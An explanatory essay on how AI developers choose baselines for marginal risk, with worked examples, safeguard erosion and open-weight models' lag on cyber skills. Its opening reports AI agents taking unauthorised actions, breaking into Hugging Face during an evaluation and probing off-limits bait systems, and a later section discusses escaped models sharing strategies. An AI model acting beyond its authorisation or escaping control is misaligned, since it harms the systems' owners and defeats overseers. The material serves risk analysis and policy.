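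Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, can also do damage that nobody asked for. OpenAI prepares for serious cyber harm from both malicious users of Astra and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The second risk became a practical concern after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI later gave models some of the hardest tasks from that evaluation in a simulated environment containing off-limits bait systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the bait systems in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, though OpenAI has since cautioned that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

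OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever outside customers use it with tools, and says this monitoring has a significant computing cost. A follower would have an obvious financial reason to skip it. But it could not justify doing so by pointing to Publisher's unmonitored agents, because an unauthorised action by one of Publisher's agents does not prevent one by Follower's.

### Adding up the risk of losing control

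The most serious version of this danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer stop it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a risky model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and note that two such models could double the probability. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1.99% with two models (1 − 0.99²) and about 9.6% with ten.

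The risks may not be independent. Developers use similar techniques, so a hidden flaw in them could make either all of their models dangerous or none. In the extreme case, where both models fail together or not at all, the second model adds no risk and the total stays at 1%. But Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies or amplify one another's harmful behaviour, which could make the combined danger greater than the sum of the separate dangers. So 1.99% is a reasonable starting estimate for two models, though the true figure could be higher or lower.

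If Follower's monitoring halved the risk from its own model, the total would fall from 1.99% to about 1.5%. The reduction would be nearly as large even if Leader's model were several times more dangerous.

This reasoning depends on the risks being small, and a critic can reverse it by assuming large ones. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has only a 10% chance of having aligned its system by then, meaning it has made the system's aims safe enough that the system won't kill everyone. Suppose also that all the developers are equally likely to be first, and that the first to build such a system settles the outcome, because an aligned system would prevent dangerous ones from arising later.

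| Number of developers | Chance that at least one builds such a system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The chance of catastrophe is nine-tenths of the chance that somebody builds the system. A third developer adds less than three percentage points to that risk, because one of the other two would probably have caused the catastrophe anyway. On these assumptions, a company that joins two reckless rivals can say it has made little difference, even though its own project is extremely dangerous.

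The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out coordination. Each of the three developers can take the other two as given and calculate that it adds 2.88 points. Those contributions total 8.64 points, but the chance of catastrophe is 89.28%, so more than 80 points of the risk are in nobody's calculation. Parfit's two shooters raise the same problem. If all three developers agreed to stop, the whole risk would disappear, so the 2.88-point figure each company can use to excuse itself is useless to a government that could bind them all.

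The example also assumes that a new competitor doesn't change how the others behave. If a third developer made everyone hurry, and this cut each one's chance of aligning its system from 10% to 5%, the chance of catastrophe would rise to 94.24%, an increase of almost eight percentage points instead of three.

A developer's safeguards can have a large effect even when its entry into the race has a small one and changes nobody else's behaviour. Suppose the third developer does much better safety work and has a 50% chance of aligning its system, while the other two stay at 10%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 89.28% to about 76%. That 13-point drop is more than four times the 2.88 points that the third developer's entry seemed to add, because it has a one in three chance of being the company whose system decides the outcome. A developer that trails by many months would be first less often,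 so its safety work would reduce the risk by less. The 76% risk is also lower than the 86.4% risk with only two developers, so on these assumptions the third company can defend joining the race only by being much more careful than its rivals.

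## Which baseline the comparison uses

Whether Follower's model counts as adding risk depends on what an evaluator compares it with. In an illustrative example, the model has a capability of 8 for hospital break-ins, and its safeguards remove half of the help it would give attackers, leaving 4. Publisher's weaker open-weight model, with a capability of 5, is also available and has no working safeguards. A regulator allows any release that gives attackers at most one point more help than the baseline.

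| Baseline | Help attackers get from it | What Follower's model adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner with ordinary tools | 0.5 | 3.5 | Fails |
| The best AI model of 2023 | 0.7 | 3.3 | Fails |
| Follower's own previous model | 3.5 | 0.5 | Passes |
| Leader's model, with its safeguards | 0.8 | 3.2 | Fails |
| Publisher's model, the most risk-enabling one available | 5 | Nothing | Passes |

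Follower's model is the same in every row. If Follower may pick the baseline after seeing the results, it can pass without improving anything.

### Five things to compare a model with

The result of comparing a model with **human performance** depends on the humans chosen. Follower's model may well be worse at break-ins than a professional security tester but better than a beginner with a search engine, so it would pass the first comparison and fail the second. The beginner is the better comparison for judging the risk to hospitals, because a professional is expensive and may refuse the job, while a model can help thousands of beginners at once. Researchers also tend to measure human performance badly. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* reviews 113 human baselines from studies of AI models and finds their methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented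 for robust comparisons.

**A fixed past date** gives a baseline that stays the same as models improve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar approach, which first estimates the risk in a scenario without large language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert feedback, and then estimates how much the models add. Loss of control is an exception. An AI system can't escape human control in a world without AI systems, so all of that risk is added risk. A past baseline also gets harder to recreate over time. Many search engines now show AI-written answers, so a control group with "only the internet" may be getting help from AI.

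**The developer's previous model** is a useful baseline for finding out what has changed. According to Williams and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute used this comparison when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. But it is a poor basis for permitting a release, because a developer that was careless with its last model gets an easier test for the next one. If the older model is closed, Follower could also strengthen that model's safeguards or withdraw it, so Follower would be treating a risk it controls as fixed. Koessler and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a baseline includes a company's own systems or only its competitors'.

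**A competitor's model** as the baseline can lead to two different conclusions, depending on what Follower compares. If it compares test scores, its model and Leader's both score 8, and Follower seems to add nothing. If it compares what attackers can get from each model, the figures are 0.8 for Leader's and 4 for Follower's. Follower can also choose which competitor to cite. Williams and colleagues consider such a baseline unusual outside AI. Their nearest parallel is biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, marked Google DeepMind down for letting such comparisons justify deployment.

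Using **the most risk-enabling model available** as the baseline gives developers no choice of competitor to compare against. But it is the most permissive AI baseline, because a release that passes against any other available model also passes against this one. It is still the right comparison for deciding whether a safeguard is redundant, because attackers who can switch models will switch to the most risk-enabling one.

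Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, object to comparing a new model only with other available models. They point out that dangerous models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread, so almost any new model can look acceptable by comparison. They are strictest about open-weight models and suggest leaving a margin of safety for them, for example by setting the limit halfway to human expert level.

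### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed frontier developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI. Two companies can therefore both report "low marginal risk" when one means that its model is hardly more useful than a search engine and the other means that its model is no more dangerous than AI models already available.

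One company may also use both kinds of baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of member companies' policies, reports that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, but kept the option of considering rivals when deciding which safeguards to require. Using both is reasonable if readers know which baseline each decision uses.

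Alaga and Chen recommend that developers make clear which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from all AI by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer can follow the first two recommendations with little difficulty. The third is much harder because no developer controls the combined risk. Preparing to reduce it requires either government powers or agreements between companies.

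The third recommendation is there because each new model can look safe against a post-AI baseline while AI as a whole becomes unacceptably dangerous. Comparison with a pre-AI baseline would reveal this, because it counts all the risk AI has added since the chosen date.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule lets each new model give attackers 10% more help than the most they can already get when it comes out. If ten releases in a row use the whole allowance, the tenth gives attackers about 2.6 times as much help as they can get today (1.1¹⁰). If the rule always measured the 10% against today's level instead, the tenth could give them at most 1.1 times as much. Assuming that break-ins rise in proportion to the help, ten a year would become 26 under the first rule and 11 under the second.

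Evaluators could easily approve increases of this size. Raman and colleagues use a 10% gain on a single measure, such as the accuracy of a model's answers, as an example of a difference that evaluators might detect but that isn't significant. They want such gains to trigger further testing, and they warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily make the total risk grow exponentially. If each release could add only a fixed amount of risk, the total would grow more slowly, but it would still grow. At 0.1 points per release, it would rise from 1 to 2 after ten releases.

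A strict rule against making things worse has no such effect by itself. Let *M* be the most help that attackers can get from any model. If every new model offers them *M* or less, the maximum stays at *M* however many are released. Accidents would still increase with the number of users, and attackers might still combine models, but in the easiest-source model the misuse risk would not change. Raman and colleagues call comparisons between successive open-weight releases a slippery slope. That description doesn't fit a strict rule that is applied correctly, but it starts to fit when developers are allowed small increases, make mistakes or rely on one another's reductions.

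Mistakes raise the baseline even if they make models too safe as often as too dangerous. Suppose every developer tries to match *M* exactly, but half of the releases turn out 10% more dangerous than *M* and half 10% less. Because the baseline is the worst model available, the more dangerous releases raise *M* for everyone who comes later, and the safer ones don't bring it back down. Each release therefore raises *M* by 5% on average, and ten releases raise it by about 63%, even though nobody has tried to exceed the limit.

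A margin of safety prevents this. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers could check whether the upper end of their uncertainty range, not just the average estimate, falls below a threshold. In this example, a developer would aim about 9% below *M*, so that a release 10% worse than intended would only just reach *M*.

In practice, mistakes in this comparison probably make safeguards too weak more often than too strong. A company judging a rival's model often depends on what the rival has published, which Williams and colleagues warn may be incomplete or exaggerate the model's abilities. The company may also miss safeguards that the rival keeps confidential or that don't show in the model's behaviour. Overestimating the model's abilities or missing its safeguards makes it seem more dangerous than it is, and so makes the company's own safeguards seem less necessary. The company also has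 a competitive motive not to check too carefully.

### When developers cite one another

Suppose Leader and Follower both have closed models with a capability of 8 and safeguards that are 90% effective, and no other model comes close. Attackers can get 0.8 from either. In July a widely shared post wrongly claims that Leader's safeguards are only 80% effective, and Follower believes it. Follower concludes that attackers can already get 1.6 from Leader, so it cuts its own safeguards to 80% to save money. In August Leader tests Follower's model, correctly finds that attackers can get 1.6 from it, and makes the same cut.

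The post about Leader is now true. Each company can justify its safeguards by citing the other's, and each is right that the risk would stay at 1.6 if it alone restored its own. An auditor who arrived in September would find both comparisons accurate. But the risk has doubled because of a mistake that no longer shows in either company's figures.

By mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to stay more protective than any rival they cited, according to the Forum's survey. Such a promise would have kept Follower slightly above 80% in July and Leader slightly above Follower in August. It stops two careful companies from lowering each other's safeguards further, but it doesn't correct the first mistake.

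The circle can also begin with a defensible decision. Williams and colleagues note that, under its 2025 policy, Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its most serious risk level. Meta might reasonably accept some extra risk because publishing a model's weights would help researchers. A second company could then cite the risk of Meta's model to weaken its own safeguards, even though its closed model doesn't offer researchers the benefits that justified Meta's decision.

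Koessler and colleagues fear that companies will relax their safeguards because they expect their competitors to do the same. If that happens, each company's forecast comes true because the companies acted on it, even if nobody releases anything.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues expect safeguards to erode in one of two ways, which they present as plausible scenarios rather than observed events. In a "race to the bottom", one company abandons the usual safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for all of them.

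Suppose five developers have equally capable closed models that each give attackers 0.8, and one developer weakens its safeguards until its model gives them 6. In the easiest-source model, the risk rises to 6 at once, whether or not the other four follow. If a regulator makes the first developer restore its safeguards a month later, the risk falls back to 0.8, provided that the others kept theirs. If they had weakened theirs to the same level, the risk stays at 6 until all five have restored them. So a safeguard that prevents no misuse this month can still be worth keeping, because it allows the risk to fall when the worst source improves.

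This reason is much weaker when the defector has published its weights, though a comparison made on a single day would not distinguish a permanent leak from a short-lived weakness.

Erosion can also be gradual, which Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Several companies each make a small cut that looks reasonable on its own, and the cuts add up unnoticed. A sudden collapse would be conspicuous enough to provoke customers, journalists or legislators, but gradual erosion could go on for years unless someone is responsible for tracking the total. Tse and colleagues give part of that responsibility to developers, who they say should periodically review whether cumulative capability trends have shifted the right threshold for release.

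*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists the failure to track risk across the whole industry as an unsolved problem. It classes this failure as a shortcoming of implementation, meaning that experts broadly agree on what is needed but organisations don't do it well. That classification seems a little optimistic, since companies still disagree about which baseline to use.

### The case against a fixed baseline

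A fixed baseline would prevent this kind of erosion, but the Frontier Model Forum gives three arguments against it. It could handicap a developer whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Developers might be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international standards. And it would not reflect changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. The Forum represents companies that would bear the costs of stricter rules, so it has an interest in making the first argument. But it also warns that a moving baseline carries the danger of "risk creep" and of irresponsible developers shifting the baseline for everyone.

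The handicap could harm the public as well as the company. In the earlier example of two chatbots that give medical advice, good safeguards on Follower's chatbot reduce the total from 150 injuries a year to 105. If the safeguards annoy a million of Follower's five million users so much that they move to Publisher, where they are ten times as likely to come to harm, the total rises to 114. That is nine more injuries than if no one had left, but still 36 fewer than without the safeguards. The safeguards would stop preventing injuries only if all five million users left.

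For this sort of harm, then, the handicap makes safeguards less beneficial but not harmful, as long as the rival's product is no worse than Follower's would be without them. The handicap is a stronger argument for weaker safeguards if a careful company might go out of business, or if its customers would move to something even worse. It is also a better argument for holding all developers to the same standard than for letting each relax separately, and the Forum says that harmonised practices would help.

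The more serious objection to a pre-AI baseline is that it may require safeguards that no longer reduce harm. In the opening table, a regulator using the 2023 baseline would make Follower cut the help its model gives from 4 to 1.7, but attackers who know about Publisher's model could still get help of 5 from it. The stricter safeguards might stop some people who would not switch to Publisher's model, but the regulator could not learn how many from the comparison with 2023.

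An old baseline may also reflect outdated defences. Tse and colleagues argue that the same capability can be above or below a danger threshold depending on how well a society can withstand its misuse. If hospitals have fixed most of the flaws that were common in 2023, help with exploiting those flaws is less dangerous now. Other kinds of help may be more dangerous if hospitals have connected more equipment to the internet. A regulator can keep 2023 as the baseline for AI while updating the information about hospitals, but this makes the comparison more complicated and easier to dispute.

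So a pre-AI baseline is better for deciding when the total has become too high, and a post-AI baseline is better for deciding whether a particular safeguard will help today. Follower could report both. "Our model gives attackers 3.3 points more than anything they had in 2023, and one point less than they can get from Publisher" is much more useful than "our model's marginal risk is low".

### A minimum level of safety

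European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but for a different purpose. Its GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues cite it as evidence that marginal risk is an established concept in other industries.

GAMAB sets a minimum level of safety. If engineers develop a safer signalling system and it becomes the state of the art, the next railway has to be at least as safe. An AI company that relaxes its safeguards to match its most dangerous rival does the opposite, because it treats the rival's poor safety as permission to lower its own.

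Follower's model fails the rule if Leader's model counts as the state of the art, because it gives attackers 4 compared with 0.8 from Leader's. It passes if Publisher's model is the baseline instead. Using Leader's model is closer to the spirit of the rule, since a model without working safeguards shouldn't count as the state of the art just because it is in use.

The first reading has limits too, because Follower's model joins Leader's on the market instead of replacing it, so the total risk can rise even if the two are equally safe. A new train often replaces an old one, and then matching its safety keeps the total risk about the same. *MARIA* (2025) is likewise a framework for comparing an AI system with the process it is meant to replace. It favors relative comparison because the true outcomes needed to measure absolute risk are often unavailable, especially for long-standing systems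 that people deem safe by convention.

GAMAB also works only if the existing level of safety is good enough to copy. Some industries therefore set absolute limits, which a company can't meet just by being safer than a competitor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers have no comparable figure, partly because nobody can yet estimate such small probabilities for their models.

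The Frontier Model Forum suggests something close to GAMAB, in which developers would commit to safety standards as stringent as the "current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards for others to meet it. Whether that would help depends on whose safeguards define the baseline. Leader's model gives attackers 0.8 and Publisher's gives them 5, so the commitment could require a large improvement from Follower if Leader sets the baseline, but none if Publisher does.

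## How quickly followers match the leader

A baseline that includes other companies' models rises whenever one of those companies releases a better one. In the hospital example, Follower matched Leader after five months, an illustrative figure. Researchers have measured real lags, mostly between closed and open-weight models, and most recent estimates are between three and eight months.

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to take its score on a test, find the earliest date when a leader's model scored at least as high, and count the time from then until the follower's release. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) did this in *How far behind is open-source AI?* using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests into one score. Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

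The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2's 3.4-month lag is the time since a model first reached the level that GLM-5.2 has now matched, so it doesn't mean that Z.AI will reach 60 in another 3.4 months. Nobody can measure how long followers take to match Fable 5 until one of them does. If Leader's hospital-hacking model were very hard to copy, followers might take two years to match it, but a researcher who checked after five months could record only that the lag was at least five months.

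### What counts as matching

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trail the world's best models by four months on average. They compared models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by taking the best open-weight model then available and finding the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better.

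Index scores are uncertain, so the index was recalculated many times from randomly resampled test results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. That is generous to followers, because a model that wins only 6% of the time is probably the worse of the two. Under a stricter rule, where the open-weight model must have the higher central estimate, the lag is six months.

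Edwards and Emberson also found an average gap of 8 points on the index (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI study found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. Open developers may have fallen slightly further behind since then, but using a different matching rule changes the estimated lag by more than the extra month.

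Followers can also take much longer than average to match a big advance. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark called WeirdML, reports that open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Only four months after its release, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, but it did not fully catch up.

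### Lags in cyber skills

The hospital case depends on skill at breaking into computers, which a general index measures only partly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested that skill directly in two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares them with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

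The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some for people with little security knowledge and others for experts. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and V4 Pro about as well as one from five months before. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

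AISI sums this up as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its tests of models from the first nine months of 2025. V4 Pro's lag on the network attack must be more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

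AISI warns against applying its figures to other capabilities. It also cautions that they don't predict whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jumps in cyber skill it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Open-weight developers took a long time to match GPT-4, which is a good reason to take that caution seriously.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer in July. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). GLM-5.2 had completed 11 steps, and the best American models 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

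Whether K3 has matched the closed models that finished first depends on how reliable it needs to be. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so ten attempts on a real hospital would be much riskier for the attacker.

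K3's lag can't be measured in two other skills. In exploit development, it hasn't caught up yet. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 tests, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. In front-end coding, it was ahead of the closed models within a day of its release, so there was no lag to measure.

A later estimate suggests that the cyber gap may have stopped narrowing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's cyber index and finds that the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed model had six to seven months earlier. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two groups use different tests, which could explain the difference.

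### One model, seven lags

Several groups compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. One comparison, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covers mathematics, science and software as well as cyber skills. The release date is the same in every row of this table.

| Who compared GLM-5.2, and on what | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
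|---|---|---|
| Z.AI's own claim, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 (May) | Under 2 months |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
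| Epoch AI, central scores on its general index | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The last row uses Epoch's best guess for each model and ignores the large uncertainty in those guesses. The range for GLM-5.2 includes the scores of both GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

GLM-5.2's developer claims the shortest lag. CAISI disputes this because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in another programming language. CAISI keeps the questions private so developers can't train on them. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, but the two models scored about the same on GPQA, a public set of difficult science questions (91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Opus 4.8).

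One explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests. Epoch AI considers this plausible and notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, so its own estimate of four months may be too short. But the contrast between GPQA and PortBench could have a simpler cause. All five models in CAISI's comparison scored between 90% and 96% on GPQA, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

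The same problem affects comparisons across years. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all historical models with one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its era. Once the leading models answer every question on a benchmark correctly, followers will appear to catch up even if the real gap hasn't changed.

### Which follower and which leader

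Four followers released models within about two weeks in April 2026. Based on the central scores in Epoch AI's table, Meta's Muse Spark was about four months behind the frontier and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 about five. Grok 4.3 Beta, from Elon Musk's xAI, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro were both more than eight months behind. Muse Spark and Grok were closed and the other two were open-weight, so a closed follower isn't always nearer the frontier than an open one.

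CAISI also put V4 Pro about eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questions that result, saying that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to much newer American ones. Epoch's scores support CAISI's estimate for this model, but they don't settle the larger question of whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing. CAISI thinks it is, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it holding fairly steady.

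Followers' lags still varied in December, when Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The fastest follower is the right one to use when judging whether attackers can get a capability elsewhere, because attackers need only one unguarded source. But its lag is a poor predictor of any other company's. Epoch's average includes only the best open-weight model on each day, so a developer that falls steadily behind or gives up doesn't affect it.

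The leaders also overtake one another. In mid-2026, Epoch counted 17 changes of leader on its index since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

A company can overtake its own model, so the seven-week figure doesn't measure the capability lag between developers. In Epoch's table, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro narrowly passed GPT-5 after two months. The first model from another developer to pass GPT-5 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, after more than three months. These models were all closed, so a short stay at the top mostly reflects how close the leading companies are to each other, and is little help in estimating when an attacker can download the capability.

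The start date of a lag is also uncertain, because a company may use a model privately for months before selling it. If Leader finished its model in January and released it in April, and Follower released a matching model in June, the lag would be two months measured from Leader's release and five measured from completion. Follower may also have used its model privately before releasing it, which would make the true lag shorter than five months.

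Restricted models have probably made followers look closer to the leader than they are. Epoch can rank only models with enough public test results, and it cautions that leading companies don't always release their best. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's partners used one such model, Mythos Preview, to find and fix software flaws before the public could have it. On CAISI's test of exploit development, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model in the comparison, and 36 points behind Mythos Preview.

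### Why followers catch up

As training methods improve, developers need less computing power each year to reach a fixed level of capability, but estimates of how much less vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) found a threefold reduction per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates a reduction of 16-fold to 60-fold per year. It forecasts about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

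The two studies cover different periods and stages of training. Ho and colleagues looked at pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and covered 2012 to 2023. MIRI's analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages. It also follows only the models that reached each level with less computing power than any before them. Its result is 16-fold using the median across levels and 60-fold using a weighted average, a choice the author calls subjective. If newer models are better tuned to the tests, all of MIRI's figures are too high.

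The difference matters a lot for a follower with a small budget. Suppose Follower has a tenth of the computing power that Leader used, and can catch up only by waiting for better methods:

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Time until Follower can match Leader's model |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh of the computing power. At that rate, the computing power needed to reach a given score would fall about 15-fold in a year, close to MIRI's lower figure. This is only a rough check, because it uses one pair of models and Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

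More efficient training helps leaders as well. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets each developer get more from the computing power it already has. If training becomes twice as efficient, a follower with 50 units of computing power can build what Leader built with 100, but Leader can now use its 100 units to build what would have taken 200. Old capabilities spread while the frontier advances, and the developers with the most computing power tend to discover new capabilities first. Followers can therefore keep matching old models for years without overtaking the leader.

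Followers also don't have to work out every method themselves, because they can read published research and build on models that other companies have released. The Decoder mentions that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, developed its own coding model from a Chinese open-weight one, so it didn't have to train a model from scratch.

A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. This probably copies some skills much more easily than others. Follower can collect thousands of good web pages if Leader's model writes them for anyone who asks, but it has far less to learn from if that model refuses to write attack code. The Decoder offers distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weak results on cyber exploits. If that is right, Leader's refusals stop attackers and also delay the day when Follower's model can help them. The joint tests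 measured the gap but not its cause, so the explanation remains a guess.

Finally, some followers get richer and buy more computing power. Z.AI's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI, and it plans a second listing to raise more money. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about three times as much computing power to train V4 Pro as it had used 16 months earlier for V3. That was still less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, yet V4 Pro is far more capable than GPT-4. Better methods, including any that DeepSeek borrowed, must account for most of that improvement.

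### What it takes to run the model

Many lag estimates compare models that companies run for customers, not models that a person can run alone. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models. Mozilla estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. But the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on the report's scale, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 below.

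Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running it takes at least eight top-end processors. An attacker who doesn't have this equipment and doesn't want to rent access must use a smaller model. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics processor trail the frontier by a year or less. For an amateur who wants to attack a hospital without any company watching, a lag of up to a year may be a better estimate than four months.

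An attacker can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. One attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. The extra attempts would help a great deal if the model fails by chance, but if it can't do one of the steps, all 70 could fail at that step.

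## What a lag of months means for when duties begin

Short lags seem to support two opposite conclusions. One is that strict duties achieve little, because Leader's safeguards protect hospitals only until Follower releases an unguarded model five months later. The other is that Follower's current position is a poor guide to its duties, because it will soon have the capabilities that are dangerous now.

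People who think strict duties achieve little can point to how fast costs fall. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Nuclear weapons are easier to control than published AI models, which can be copied without any scarce material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nonproliferation has been enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

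Whether a lag of a few months makes strict duties pointless depends on how much those months matter. Follower's present duties depend on how long its safeguards take to build.

### Counting back from the day Follower catches up

Suppose, for illustration, that Leader's model crosses the dangerous level in month 0, Follower's model crosses it in month 5, and adequate safeguards take nine months to build. To be ready in month 5, Follower has to start in month −4, four months before any model can guide a beginner through a hospital break-in.

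If Follower's duty begins only when its own model reaches that level, it starts work in month 5 and finishes in month 14. For those nine months, it has to either sell an unprotected model or keep a finished one off the market. If the duty begins when Leader crosses the level, Follower finishes in month 9, still four months after its own model reaches the level.

In the first case, the gap equals the building time, however long the lag is. In the second case, it equals the building time minus the lag, or zero if the lag exceeds the building time.

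| Capability lag | Time to build safeguards | Latest safe start | Gap if Follower starts when it catches up | Gap if Follower starts when Leader crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 9 months | Month −4 | 9 months | 4 months |
| 2 months | 9 months | Month −7 | 9 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | Month 3 | 9 months | None |
| 5 months | 1 month | Month 4 | 1 month | None |
| 5 months | 24 months | Month −19 | 24 months | 19 months |

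Follower can harmlessly wait for Leader before starting on its safeguards if it can build them at least as fast as it can catch up. Waiting until it has caught up is harmless only if it can build them almost instantly, or if an equally good unguarded model is already available and the safeguards would stop few attackers.

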